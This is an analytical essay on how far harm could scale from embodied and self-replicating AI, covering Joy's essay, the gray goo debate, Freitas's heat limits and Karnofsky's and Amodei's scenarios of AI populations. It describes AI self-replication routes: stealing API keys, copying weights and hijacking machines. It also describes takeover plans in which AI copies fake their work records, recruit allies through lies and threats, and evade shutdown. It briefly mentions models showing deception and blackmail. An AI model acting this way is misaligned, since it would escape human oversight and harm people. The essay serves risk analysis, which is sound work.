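# Embodied and Self-Replicating AI: How Far and How Fast Harm Could Scale

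## A chatbot with a body or the power to copy itself

A chatbot is a program that answers typed messages with text. It is built on a language model, which has learned to predict the next words from an enormous amount of writing. Because the model only produces text, it can do harm only through people who read that text and act on it. This would change if it could also move things in the physical world or make working copies of itself. AI risk researchers ask how much harm each ability would make possible, and how fast that harm could grow compared with harm from earlier technologies.

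A machine can have one of these powers without the other. A welding robot in a car factory has a body but cannot make another robot, while a computer worm, a program that spreads between computers without a person's help, copies itself but has no body. Popular accounts tend to conflate the two powers because a robot that builds more robots has both. However, the computer scientist Bill Joy based his well-known warning of 2000 mainly on self-copying.

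### From text to action

A language model becomes an AI agent when somebody connects it to software that carries out its output as actions. This software, called the harness, sends the model a task and a list of commands it can use. The model's reply contains one of those commands, such as one to open a file or load a web page. The harness runs the command, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model for another reply. After a few hundred rounds of this loop, the agent may have written and tested a program, or moved money between accounts. The weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model, don't change during this process, so the same file that answers homework questions can also be used in an agent.

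Tests of a bare model can understate what it will do in use, because tools and harnesses add abilities after training. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) calls this "systems gain". Its example is Big Sleep, in which Google DeepMind joined a language model to a code browser and a debugger. Big Sleep was the first such agent to find a zero-day, a security flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about. *Position* also describes an "embodiment gain", which comes from attaching a model to sensors and to actuators, the parts that turn a command into physical movement or force. This shifts the model's capabilities "from merely informational to physical". *Position* lists embodiment gain among those that may become prominent in future, whereas the gain from tools already exists.

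### Three routes to a physical effect

The obvious way to give a model a body is to put it in a robot of its own. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) define embodied AI as AI systems that are grounded in the physical world and learn through perception and action. They place it at the overlap between classical robots, many of which lack autonomy, and AI agents, many of which lack bodies. They also concede that the term is partly a marketing device. Such a machine can hit or cut someone directly, even without bad intent. In one of their examples, a humanoid robot sets a full glass of milk on a tilted table because it fails to predict what will happen next.

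But a body also confines the model that runs it. Scientific American's *Scientists Are Putting ChatGPT Brains Inside Robot Bodies*, an early report on such experiments, described a Florida firm, Levatas, that linked ChatGPT to a robot dog for inspecting industrial sites. The dog could take spoken orders and report on its last patrol. It worked because it stayed in the settings its makers had planned for. In the report's example, a robot with a two-fingered gripper cannot fillet a salmon, even though a language model can explain how. The roboticist Karol Hausman said the bottleneck was "simple things like opening drawers and moving objects". Robots have improved since then, and Perlo and colleagues mention some that have finished half-marathons and others that unpack groceries with little prior context. But however well engineers turn words into movement, a model in a robot can do only what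 that robot's motors, hands and battery allow, in the one place where the robot is.

An agent can also reach the physical world through machines that already exist. Computers control cars, drones, warehouse trucks, and the pumps and valves of a waterworks. An agent doesn't need a robot if it has access to one of these computers, whether the owner granted the access or the agent broke in. Perlo and colleagues expect robots themselves to become targets as AI systems get better at cyberattacks. The existing machines may be far heavier and stronger than anything in a robotics laboratory, but they can make only the movements they were built to make. A valve, for example, can only open and close. Many industrial machines also have a mechanical safety device that no software can override.

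The last route is to act through people. An agent with an email account and some money can order goods, hire a courier or pay a stranger to do a small job whose purpose they never learn. People can open drawers easily, so this route avoids the bottleneck that Hausman described. But it is slower than software, and each person may refuse, ask questions or call the police. Even a chatbot with no tools has a weak form of this route, since it can persuade the person typing to it. Lacking a body therefore limits physical harm but doesn't rule it out.

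### Copying software and building machines

A system self-replicates when it makes a working copy of itself that can act and make further copies. For software, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report on the testing of AI models, lists what the agent must put on the other machine: the weights, the application code, and the runtime environment (the supporting programs the code needs to run). The agent must do this without human supervision. A copy that the system sets up itself is called a replica. When a company starts ten thousand running copies of a model to serve its customers, those copies are called instances, and the model has not self-replicated.

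It is easy to count too many replicas. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, treat a population of AI agents as an ecologist would treat a population of animals, and they add one to the count only when a further active system exists that can help to add more. A copied file does not qualify, and neither does a hijacked computer with nothing running on it. They list several ways for the population to grow:

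- Agents could steal the keys that let programs use a model on its owner's servers, and run more agents there.
- They could break into other people's computers and install an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download.
- They could carry off their own weights and start them elsewhere.
- They could recruit AI systems that are already running.

A developer keeps more control over agents that use a stolen API key than over agents that run on a copy of the weights on someone else's server. It can cancel the key immediately, which stops every agent that depends on it, but it has no similar way to stop agents that run on the copied weights.

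Hintze (2026) points out in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that copying weights takes few resources and produces an exact copy. By contrast, to build a second physical machine, somebody or something has to supply metal, motors, chips and energy, and then assemble the parts in the right order. Engineers use the term "closure" for the share of its own parts and inputs that a self-replicating factory or machine can make for itself. A robot arm that assembles robot arms from bought components has low closure, so its growth depends on the people who sell the components.

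Machines that build copies of themselves also raise a logical puzzle, which the mathematician John von Neumann solved in lectures at the end of the 1940s. A machine that builds from a plan must carry the plan, and its offspring will need the plan too. If the plan has to show everything the offspring contains, it must include a picture of itself, which must include another picture of the plan, and so on without end.

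Von Neumann's answer was to have the machine use its description twice, in two different ways. His design has three units. Unit A builds whatever machine a description specifies. Unit B copies a description without interpreting it. Unit C controls the other two. Write φ(X) for the description of a machine X, and give the whole assembly the description of itself, φ(A+B+C). Then:

1. C sets B to work, and B duplicates φ(A+B+C) as one would photocopy a page in an unknown language.
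2. C sets A to work, and A follows the description as instructions and builds a new A+B+C.
3. C attaches a copy of the description to the new machine and releases it.

The result is a second A+B+C that carries φ(A+B+C) and can repeat the process. The description doesn't have to describe itself, because the machine follows it to build A+B+C and copies it in a separate step. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, identifies this double use as the fundamental aspect of the design, and Pesavento's version, in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*, uses the tape in the same two ways. A weight file is also used both ways. The copy command treats it as a string of digits, and the receiving computer then runs it.

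Von Neumann noted that if any other device is added to the description, the machine will also build that device each time it reproduces. The device could be a tool or a weapon. He made two large simplifications by imagining the machine floating among an unlimited supply of parts and leaving the question of energy for later. His argument shows that self-reproduction involves no contradiction, but not what a real machine would cost or how long it would take.

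A real machine could be less ambitious than von Neumann's, which could build anything its parts allowed. A passage in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* calls that "absurdly overkill" for a machine that only has to build itself. A replicator also doesn't have to be self-sufficient. Hintze observes that no known organism is. Viruses, for example, borrow a host's machinery, and humans need amino acids they cannot make. A language model that depends on human suppliers for chips and electricity can still replicate, but its dependence gives those suppliers a way to stop it.

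### How a population of copies grows

If every copy makes further copies at a steady rate, the population doubles at regular intervals:

N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/T)

Here N0 is the starting number of copies, t is the elapsed time, and T is the doubling time. Ten doublings turn one copy into 1,024, and twenty turn it into 1,048,576. Going from one copy to a million therefore takes about 20 hours if the doubling time is one hour, and about 20 years if it is one year. Halfway through, there are only about a thousand copies, 0.1% of the final number. Someone who notices the problem at that point has about ten hours left to act with the shorter doubling time and about ten years with the longer one.

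The doubling time has parts, and Crawley and Tanaka's model separates them. Suppose that each agent, working independently, makes one attempt to add others in every interval τ. The attempt succeeds with probability q, a success adds κ agents on average, and in the same interval a fraction μ of the existing agents disappears because money runs out or defenders shut them down. The population then follows

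N(t) = N(0) × exp[(κq − μ)t/τ]

which is the doubling formula again with T = τ ln 2 / (κq − μ). Take some invented figures. An attempt lasts a day, half the attempts succeed, each success adds one agent, and defenders remove a tenth of the agents daily. The doubling time is about 1.7 days. If the defenders manage to remove half the agents each day, growth stops, though the agents are as capable as before. Crawley and Tanaka present this as a toy theory, and nobody should take a forecast from it. Its use is to show that successful copying is not enough: additions have to outpace losses.

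Epidemiologists express the same condition with the reproduction number, R, which here is the average number of new working copies that each copy produces. The population grows if R is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. R equals κq/μ, which is 5 with the invented figures and drops to 1 when defenders remove half the agents a day. R doesn't measure speed, so a worm that makes two copies in a minute and a factory that makes two factories in a decade both have an R of 2.

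Every population eventually runs short of machines, materials, energy or targets, and the number at which growth stops is its ceiling. The simplest way to model this is to multiply the growth rate by (1 − N/K), where K is the ceiling. Growth is then almost exponential while N is small, runs at half the original rate per copy when N is half of K, and approaches zero as N approaches K. If only 10,000 computers can run the model, growth looks unstoppable for a dozen doublings but ends soon after the thirteenth, well short of the million copies in the example. Crawley and Tanaka explicitly assume that resources are not scarce.

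The effect shows up in measurements of R. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a study of attacks that pass from one AI agent to another, calculates R as the mean number of further agents each infected agent infects. R drops once few clean agents are left, so the study gives separate values for agents infected early and later. An R measured in the first days of an outbreak will overstate later spread.

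### What fixes the scale of harm

Four quantities determine the scale of harm: the harm each copy does, the speed of copying, the maximum number of copies, and how hard the copies are to stop. A body mostly changes the harm per copy. A million replicas that each send one fraudulent email may do less damage than one lorry driven into a crowd, and the millionth email to the same people probably adds very little harm. The ability to self-copy changes the number of copies and therefore how much time people have to respond.

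The least settled of the four is how hard a population of replicas would be to stop. Landymore's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes Jeffrey Ladish, director of Palisade Research, a safety group that has reported AI models copying themselves onto other machines. Ladish warns that we are rapidly approaching a point where "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI". Hintze thinks the covert spread of a current large model would be easy to detect because storing and running one takes so much computing power, though he allows that better hardware and algorithms may change this. The disagreement depends partly on model size, since a small model is easier to hide but can do less once hidden.

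A system with a body and the power to copy itself could grow by copying its software into existing robots, perhaps as fast as a file transfer, until it ran out of compatible ones. After that it would have to build new robots, which would be limited by the speed of mining, manufacture and assembly.

| Case | Example | What limits the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Neither power | A chatbot on a company's servers | What readers do with its text; the company can switch it off |
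| Body only | One robot under a model's control | The strength, reach and battery of one machine; people nearby can disable it |
| Copies only | Replicas on many computers | The supply of suitable computers, detection, and the need for existing machines or people to produce any physical effect |
| Both | Replicas in existing robots, or robots that build robots | First the number of compatible robots; after that closure, materials, energy and building time |

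## The argument that self-replication makes harm larger

Von Neumann's design shows that a machine can build a copy of itself, but not whether this is a reason to worry. Writers have worried about it since the 1910s, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. The best-known version of the worry is *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay published in Wired magazine in April 2000. Joy argued that three technologies of the twenty-first century were more dangerous than the weapons of the twentieth, chiefly because their products could multiply. He was then chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems and had spent much of the previous 25 years working on computer networks.

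### Joy's premises

Joy doesn't set out his case in steps, but it comes to roughly this:

1. The weapons of mass destruction of the 20th century were hard to make. A nuclear weapon took rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons tended to take large-scale programmes.
2. Genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building with individual atoms and molecules) will need no rare materials or large facilities. Knowledge alone will be enough, so individuals and small groups could cause destruction on a scale once reserved for states.
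3. The products of these technologies can copy themselves. A bomb "is blown up only once", whereas one robot, germ or nanomachine can become many.
4. Companies are developing all three for profit, so governments can't confine the work to a few national laboratories.
5. Defences would arrive too late, or would be as dangerous as the things they defend against.
6. The only realistic answer is therefore "relinquishment", by which Joy means giving up certain lines of research.

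The argument depends mainly on the claim about copying, because repeated doubling can make up for a small harm per copy. Suppose a bomb does damage B and each copy of a device does much less damage, h. The copies together match the bomb after log₂(B/h) doublings. A device that does a millionth of the bomb's damage needs only about 20 doublings to match it, and one more to do twice as much. Halving the damage per copy delays the match by only one doubling. This holds only if each copy adds as much damage as the one before and the population can grow large enough.

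### Old weapons that already multiply

Joy's contrast between the two centuries doesn't work for biological weapons. He lists them among the old dangers, although bacteria and viruses have always multiplied. His main fear about genetic engineering, a "White Plague", is also a biological weapon. He takes the name from a novel in which a molecular biologist releases a disease to avenge his murdered family. Genetic engineering would change who can make such a weapon. Joy comes close to conceding this when he praises the United States for abandoning its biological weapons, writing that they take an enormous effort to create but "could from then on easily be duplicated".

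Even a weapon made of living things may not spread from person to person. Anthrax bacteria multiply inside a person who inhales them but rarely pass to anyone else, so an anthrax attack, like a bomb, harms the people it reaches and then stops. Smallpox does pass from person to person, so it can harm more people than the original attack reached. How far the harm spreads depends on the reproduction number, the average number of people each victim infects, and we can infer little about it from self-replication inside each victim.

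Joy's remark about duplication also exposes a problem with his claim that knowledge alone will be enough. Copying makes every unit after the first cheap, but somebody still has to make the first. AI has the same cost structure. Few organisations can afford the vast computing power needed to train a leading language model, but anyone with suitable hardware can run a model once its developer has released the weights.

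Later copies need inputs too, and knowledge alone can't supply the parts for a robot. Germs and software can use existing hosts and computers, so the premise is more plausible for them than for robots.

### Why Joy left computers out

Joy knew that programs can copy themselves, but he worried less about them because replication in a computer network "can be a nuisance" and at worst disables a machine or brings down a network. He thought the newer technologies carried a much greater risk because their copies could do damage in the physical world.

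This exclusion holds only if the damage stays inside the computers, and it doesn't when the computers control equipment. Suppose a program copies itself onto the controllers of 10,000 water pumps. It can then stop those pumps or run them until they break, without anyone having built a new pump. The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant in a similar way. Joy missed this, although some of his own work at Sun prepared for "pervasive computing", in which computers are everywhere.

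An AI agent would widen the gap in Joy's reasoning. A conventional worm carries fixed instructions for the equipment its author planned for, but an agent could, at least in principle, read the manual for an unfamiliar controller and work out how to use it.

A self-copying program is still not the kind of replicator that Joy feared most, because copying software adds no machines to the world. The harm can't exceed what existing connected machines can do, plus whatever people do on the program's behalf. Within that limit, the harm could grow as fast as software can spread. Separating programs that can reach equipment or people from programs that can't is better than separating computers from the three newer technologies, as Joy did.

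### Drexler's replicators

Joy took the most extreme part of his argument from *Engines of Creation*, a 1986 book by the engineer K. Eric Drexler. Drexler imagined "assemblers", molecule-sized machines that would build objects by placing molecules one at a time. An assembler able to build almost anything could build another assembler. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a milder version in which one device in a bath of special chemicals doubles about forty times, becoming trillions in little more than ten hours. The growth stops when the chemicals run out.

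The danger would come from a replicator that didn't need the bath. Drexler described artificial "plants" that crowd out real ones, with leaves no more efficient than solar cells. He also described tough "bacteria" that eat anything, spread on the wind like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust in days. People in the field called this the "gray goo" problem. The name was meant to suggest that something could defeat all other life and still be uninteresting, not that the replicators had to be gray or gooey.

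Drexler thought such machines could easily be too tough and fast to stop "at least if we make no preparation", and he proposed a defensive shield of nanomachines that would work like an immune system. But Joy argued that nothing could prevent such a shield from developing an autoimmune disorder and attacking the biosphere itself. He also thought the breakthrough that would make assemblers possible was quite likely to come within 20 years, but more than 26 years later nobody has built one.

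### How fast could replicators eat the biosphere?

Drexler gave no calculation to support his "matter of days." Soon after Joy's essay appeared, Robert Freitas, who worked at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, supplied one in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000). ("Ecophagy" means eating the environment.) Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, had several concerns about the paper but thanked Freitas for bringing concrete numbers to a debate that had mostly relied on generalities.

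Freitas begins with copying speed alone. If every part goes to work as soon as it is finished, the mass of replicators grows as

M(t) = M₀ × e^(t/τ)

where M₀ is the mass of the first replicator and τ is the time it takes to make its own mass. He estimates that the smallest workable replicator would contain about 70 million atoms, weigh 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg and have a τ of about 100 seconds. All life on Earth weighs about 5 × 10¹⁵ kg and is 23% carbon, so it holds enough carbon for some 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg of carbon-rich machines. Solving for t gives

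t = τ × ln(M/M₀) ≈ 100 × 76 = 7,600 seconds

or just over two hours. The fastest bacteria need 15 to 20 minutes for a single generation.

Freitas then adds physical limits. Distance is a weak one. Replicators moving at the speed of an average wind would take about a month to cover the globe from a single site, but about 40 minutes from a million evenly spaced sites. Scarce materials are a stronger limit, because existing paper designs call for more sulphur than living things or rocks readily provide. Waiting for it could make each copy take up to 41 times as long. That would stretch two hours to a little under four days, which is still within Drexler's "matter of days".

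Waste heat is far more restrictive. Freitas assumes that making a kilogram of replicators releases about 100 megajoules (MJ) of heat, a figure he takes from Drexler's estimate for chemical processes that nobody has designed to save energy. The Earth can lose that heat only by radiating it into space, and the amount it radiates depends on its temperature. For any global temperature T, the heat that replicators can release without pushing the temperature higher is

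P = 4πR²εσT⁴ − P(sun)

where R is the Earth's radius, ε measures how well its surface radiates, σ is a physical constant and P(sun) is the heat that arrives from the sun. If T is 4°C above its starting value, P is about 10¹⁶ watts. That is roughly 800 times the 1.2 × 10¹³ watts that Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, gives for all human energy use in 1998. At 100 MJ per kilogram, it allows about 100,000 tonnes of new replicators per second.

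This is a fixed amount per second, so growth stops being exponential. Each doubling now takes about twice as long as the one before. With a 4°C rise, the last doubling takes about 20 months. Freitas gives 20 months as the time for the whole process, but by his own rule the heat-limited stage should last about twice as long as its final doubling.

Replicators can grow faster if the planet is allowed to get hotter. In Freitas's example of a world at 27°C, about 19°C above his starting point, the heat limit starts to slow growth when replicators weigh only 0.001% as much as all living things. The remaining doublings, about 17 of them, take about seven months, compared with 20 minutes without the heat limit. To complete the last doubling in 12 days, the replicators would have to raise the average surface temperature to the boiling point of water.

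Freitas concludes that replicators could not spread quickly without being easy to notice. He expects climate monitoring to detect them immediately at around 4°C of warming. Slower replicators would give off less heat, but they would need years, and regrowth would replace some of the biomass they ate. He estimates that they might have to remove between 0.4% and 10% of the world's biomass each year to outpace regrowth. He recommends constant infrared surveillance by satellite, research into defences, and an immediate international moratorium on building autonomous foraging replicators from nonbiological hardware.

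All energy use ends as heat, so the same physics applies beyond nanomachines. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) applies it to technological civilisations on Earth-like planets. But a planetary heat limit offers little protection against robots or computers, because a population of machines could do terrible damage while using a tiny fraction of 10¹⁶ watts.

### Where Freitas's limits are weakest

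The results depend heavily on the figure of 100 MJ per kilogram. Drexler had also suggested that very efficient processes might release only 0.1 MJ per kilogram, in which case the last doubling, with the same 4°C rise, would take about 14 hours. Freitas replies that nobody has a design anywhere near that efficient. Even after eons of evolution, photosynthetic life takes in about 38 MJ per kilogram of carbon it fixes. That is a good reason to doubt the lower figure for early machines, but it doesn't rule it out for later ones. In *Re* (2001), a mailing list exchange, one participant dismissed most such power calculations as "largely bogus" because it was too early for anything definite.

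Another weakness is that Freitas mostly calculates the time needed to convert the whole biosphere, when people would be dead long before that. McCluskey pointed out that a replicator could turn 10% of the local biomass into copies and store the rest, so the destruction would spread about ten times as fast for the same heat. He suspected that any heat limit should start from the least energy needed to disable living things, which may be far less than the energy needed to rebuild them as machines. This seems right, and it applies beyond nanotechnology to any replicator that can do harm with what it finds, without converting everything first.

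Some of Freitas's own scenarios also cast doubt on his claim that vigilant monitoring would catch every case early. In one, solar-powered "gray dust" builds itself from carbon dioxide in the air. Starting from one particle, and ignoring the time it takes to spread, the dust blocks 1% of sunlight after 1.85 days and all of it after 2 days. Instruments that detect a 1% dimming would leave about three and a half hours to respond. Freitas proposes to clear the air with fine nets carried by defensive nanorobots, but a single sweep would take about 24 hours. He answers that better dust monitors might find the particles much earlier, and that the defenders can catch up once the sky is dark, because the dust then has too little light to keep growing exponentially. But someone would have to build both the monitors and the defenders in advance.

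Freitas takes deliberate attacks even more seriously. An attacker could have replicators multiply quietly, stop, and then use all their energy to destroy. Defenders would have the advantage during the quiet phase, because disabling a machine takes less effort than building one. Once the destruction began, Freitas thinks, only defences prepared beforehand would remain fully effective. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, added in the same exchange of *Re* that heat hampers defenders more than attackers, because a defender has to avoid burning the leaf it is protecting and an attacker doesn't.

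### Exponential growth without free replicators

By 2004 Drexler was trying to calm the fear he had started. He and Chris Phoenix published the paper "Safe Exponential Manufacturing". Its message, as Drexler (2004) summarized it in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, was that molecular manufacturing is simpler and more efficient with machines that don't replicate themselves.

A replicator that operates in the wild has to find raw materials, process them, power itself and carry its own instructions. These abilities don't help a manufacturer make a product, and a factory can leave all of them to suppliers and still grow quickly. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes an example in which tiny robotic arms on two facing surfaces assemble more arms, and their number keeps doubling until the surfaces are full. The parts, power and control signals all come from outside, so the suppliers can stop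 the growth.

The argument is strongest against accidents. Joy feared that gray goo could escape through a simple laboratory mishap, and that commercial pressure would drive companies towards it. If Phoenix and Drexler are right, that pressure instead favours factories that can't survive outside. Freitas agrees that an accident is unlikely, because designing a replicator that could eat all kinds of living matter would take a long, deliberate effort. Neither argument rules out deliberate harm. Drexler accepted that the laws of physics permit runaway replicators, and someone who wanted a weapon would want the features that a manufacturer leaves out.

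### Can society slow it down?

In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000), John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, accused Joy of tunnel vision. They recalled that futurists of the 1950s had predicted a nuclear power plant in every home. Protesters, regulators, treaties and the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl greatly slowed the spread of nuclear power. Genetically modified crops had looked unstoppable barely a year before Brown and Duguid wrote, but Monsanto had since suspended its research on sterile seeds and consumers were boycotting modified foods.

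Brown and Duguid also thought Joy skipped the hard steps. Joy had written that an intelligent robot might be possible by 2030, and that a species of self-copying robots would then be only a small step away. Brown and Duguid wrote that futurologists tend to count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million". They considered replicating robots a remote prospect, and thought computers were about as far as ever from the language, learning and common sense of a five-year-old.

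Later developments have undermined that last judgment, at least for language. Their point about skipped steps has held up better, because a machine that can explain how to build a motor still needs a supply of motors. Their historical examples are also good evidence that people can restrain a technology while companies are still developing it and need customers and permits.

They are much weaker evidence about what happens after a replicator gets loose. Boycotts and treaties take months or years, so they can work against something that doubles every year but not against something that doubles every hour. A small group that wants to cause harm also doesn't care about consumer opinion. Joy's own proposal, however, was a social control, and Brown and Duguid acknowledge that warnings like his help bring about the response that proves the warnings wrong.

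### What still stands

Joy was right that copying can make a weak device dangerous, and that this happens fastest where the copies find their inputs ready-made. His claim that small groups will need only knowledge could be true only after someone else has paid for the first working replicator. The prediction that gray goo could destroy the biosphere in hours or days depends on machines that don't exist and on an energy efficiency that nobody knows how to reach.

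His case for relinquishment is also in doubt. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Ralph Merkle argue that attempts to block the research would fail, and would mainly hold back the responsible groups that might otherwise build defences. Their second claim looks stronger than their first. A ban that only careful people obey is plainly bad policy, but the claim that bans would fail sits awkwardly with Freitas's own earlier call for a moratorium on the most dangerous experiments, which would make little sense if bans never worked.

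Gray goo became less frightening because someone would have to design a nanomachine specially to live and multiply in the wild, and few people have a reason to do so. This may be the most useful part of the debate for AI, because developers do have a reason to build agents with many of the skills they would need to copy themselves. Developers want agents to install programs, rent servers and fix whatever goes wrong, and an agent could use the same skills to set up a copy of itself.

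## The argument that many copies are dangerous without bodies

Developers also have a commercial reason to run as many copies of a good model as they can find work for, so a huge population of AI agents could exist before any agent had copied itself. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky (2022) argued that such a population could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, even if no copy was smarter than a person and none had a body. He was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on AI risk.

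Earlier versions of this worry mostly relied on AI being smarter than humans. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, imagined a system with "cognitive superpowers" that could invent new weapons and outplan any human opponent. Karnofsky thinks AI would be dangerous even without superior intelligence, because copies with ordinary human abilities could win through numbers and resources.

### Several hundred million copies

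Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so anyone with enough computers to train a human-level system also has enough to run a great many copies of it.

To estimate how many, Karnofsky supposes that somebody trains such a system around 2036, and that it can do more or less anything a person can do when working remotely from a computer. He adapts his costs from a report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who used comparisons with the human brain to estimate how much computing a system like this would need. He assumes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations to train it and 10¹⁴ operations per second to run one copy. The computing that went into training would then pay for

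10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

of a single copy's work. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so this is about 317 million years of work, or 317 million copies for a year each. That is over 100 times the active and reserve strength of the US armed forces, and about 6% of the world's five billion people of working age.

The number of copies that could run at once depends on how long training took. If it took a year, the same machines could run 317 million copies at once for as long as their owner paid for electricity. If the same training took six months, the machines must be twice as fast, so they could run twice as many copies. The developer must still have the machines when training ends, or be able to rent them again.

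The estimate is sensitive to how much computing power it takes to run a copy. Karnofsky's figure for this is about a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. He chose inputs that fit an early arrival date, and he says that using her central estimates throughout would give an even larger population. That can only be true if her estimates raise the computing power needed for training by a larger factor than the computing power needed for running. If running a copy takes ten times more computing power and the training figure stays the same, the estimate falls to about 32 million copies, which is still more than ten times the size of the US armed forces but only 0.6% of the world's working-age population.

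Neither figure comes close to the human population, so the argument also depends on the copies multiplying. Karnofsky expects them to earn money and rent more hardware, which could quickly take their number into the billions. They could also research ways to run more copies on the same hardware. Starting from 32 million copies instead of 317 million adds only about 3.3 doublings on the way to any larger number. But without gains in efficiency, three billion copies would need about ten times the hardware of the first 317 million, and they couldn't rent that much until enough chips had been made.

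A company would start the first few hundred million copies, so this part of the argument doesn't depend on whether models can copy themselves today. Self-replication matters more in Karnofsky's other scenario, where people cautiously run only a few human-level systems. He considers that scenario more dangerous in many ways, because a single escaped system could copy itself with little competition for server space.

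### Fewer copies that work faster

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, expects fewer but faster workers, and sooner. His 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* describes "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It has no body but can do anything a person can do through a computer, including ordering materials and directing experiments. The computers used to train it could run millions of instances, which he says matches the computing clusters projected for about 2027, and each instance would work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and elsewhere in the essay asks readers to picture 50 million such people.

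If we multiply instances by speed, one million instances at 10 times human speed do as much thinking as 10 million people, and five million at 100 times human speed do as much as 500 million. Karnofsky's estimate falls within that range, but this is weak confirmation because both men assume that a developer can use its training computers to run copies.

Amodei adds that the response time of the physical world, or of other software, may limit the instances. A simple formula shows how severe this limit can be. Suppose a fraction w of a job consists of waiting for something that no amount of thinking can hurry, and an AI system does the rest s times faster than a person. The whole job then goes faster by a factor of

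1 ÷ (w + (1 − w)/s)

If waiting takes up half the job, a system that thinks 100 times faster than a person still finishes less than twice as fast. If waiting takes up a tenth, it finishes about nine times as fast. An instance that searches a program for security flaws may hardly wait at all, whereas one that develops a drug has to wait for cells to grow. Extra copies can run more experiments at once if they have enough laboratories, but they can't make any one experiment finish sooner. Thinking speed therefore matters most for harm done through software.

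### Hands that belong to someone else

To explain how AI systems could be dangerous without bodies, Karnofsky imagines a population of highly skilled humans on another planet, as large as ours and growing rapidly, who are trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about them, and therefore about an equally large population of AI systems.

These systems would act through people and machines that already exist, as a single agent could, but on a much larger scale. Karnofsky expects each copy to be about as skilled as highly paid scientists, software engineers or financial traders, so together they could earn a great deal of money. They could use it to pay human allies to rent servers, buy property and sign contracts. They could also win allies with threats, lies or honest promises to treat them well once AI systems are in charge. The copies could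 operate robots and military equipment remotely.

Amodei calls the lack of a body the best possible counterargument to the fear that his country of geniuses could take over the world, and he gives much the same reply. The systems could seize machines such as self-driving cars, or speed up robotics research and build their own. He also doubts that they would need a physical presence, because people already do many things for others they have never met. RAND, an American research organisation that works on security policy, has warned that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from becoming bodies for hostile AI systems, although it expects the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most contexts.

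The reply is convincing about money, since anyone who can work online can be paid online. Allies are harder to recruit in large numbers, because each new one might talk. If each person the copies try to recruit has a 1% chance of taking a convincing story to the police, the chance that nobody has done so after 500 attempts is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, which is less than 1%. Hundreds of millions of copies can make more attempts, which makes a leak more likely. The copies would do better to offer ordinary-looking jobs to people who never learn the purpose, but those people would be less useful when the plan required them to break the law openly.

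### Whether the systems would try

Karnofsky asks readers to grant that "for some weird reason" people keep designing AI systems that coordinate with one another to overthrow humanity. He leaves the reasons for other essays and argues only about whether the attempt could succeed. To forecast a takeover, one would have to multiply the probability that such an attempt succeeds by the probability that these systems exist and make it, which the essay doesn't estimate.

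He still thinks anyone who accepts his conclusion should already be worried. He argues that few things could end human civilisation if they tried, so before building one we should ask why it wouldn't be dangerous. This is a reasonable way to decide who has the burden of proof, but it doesn't make the first probability high.

Amodei rejects confident answers in both directions about whether AI systems will try to seize power. He argues that developers can't simply rely on training to prevent it, since AI systems have already shown deception, blackmail and other behaviour that nobody wanted. But he thinks people who consider a bid for power inevitable mistake "a vague conceptual argument" for proof, partly because they picture a system with a single narrow goal. Real models seem to pick up many humanlike motives from the text they learn from. He concludes that the risk is real, but that first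 principles don't make it inevitable or even probable.

### Switching off the servers

Hostile copies stop running when someone cuts the power to their computers, which Karnofsky admits would make a takeover harder. If the plan became obvious, people could shut down or attack the few sites that hold most of the servers. He therefore expects the copies to behave well at first and look for an "AI headquarters", his term for property where they could safely run servers and build equipment.

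He suggests several ways to get such a site. Human allies could buy it, so that it officially belonged to a person. Copies inside an AI company could make the company's own data centre their headquarters by finding security flaws and faking the records of their work, so that staff saw only a profitable business. Systems that already operated military drones could defend some territory or strike a deal with a government. He thinks other countries might hesitate to attack a site that had enough weapons and allies, as they do with many small states.

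Karnofsky believes that a relatively modest amount of property could hold a huge population. His own estimate of the computing power each copy needs makes this doubtful, at least with current hardware. One per cent of his original population is about three million copies, which would need 3 × 10²⁰ operations per second. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, does about 10¹⁵ operations per second at best and draws up to 700 watts. Three million copies would therefore need about 300,000 chips and more than 200 megawatts of power, before cooling, which would be very hard to conceal. Three thousand copies would need only about 300 chips, and a human ally could rent those without looking unusual. Better chips would lower both requirements. The outcome therefore depends a great deal on how much a few thousand skilled copies could achieve before they had to expand enough to be noticed.

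Once copies had spread around the world, stopping them would be much more difficult. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three methods that the United States might be able to use worldwide, alone and at short notice:

- **Electromagnetic pulses.** Nuclear explosions high above the ground could damage electronics, but each would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take roughly 150 of them. Ordinary building materials would weaken the pulse, and other nuclear powers might think they were under attack.
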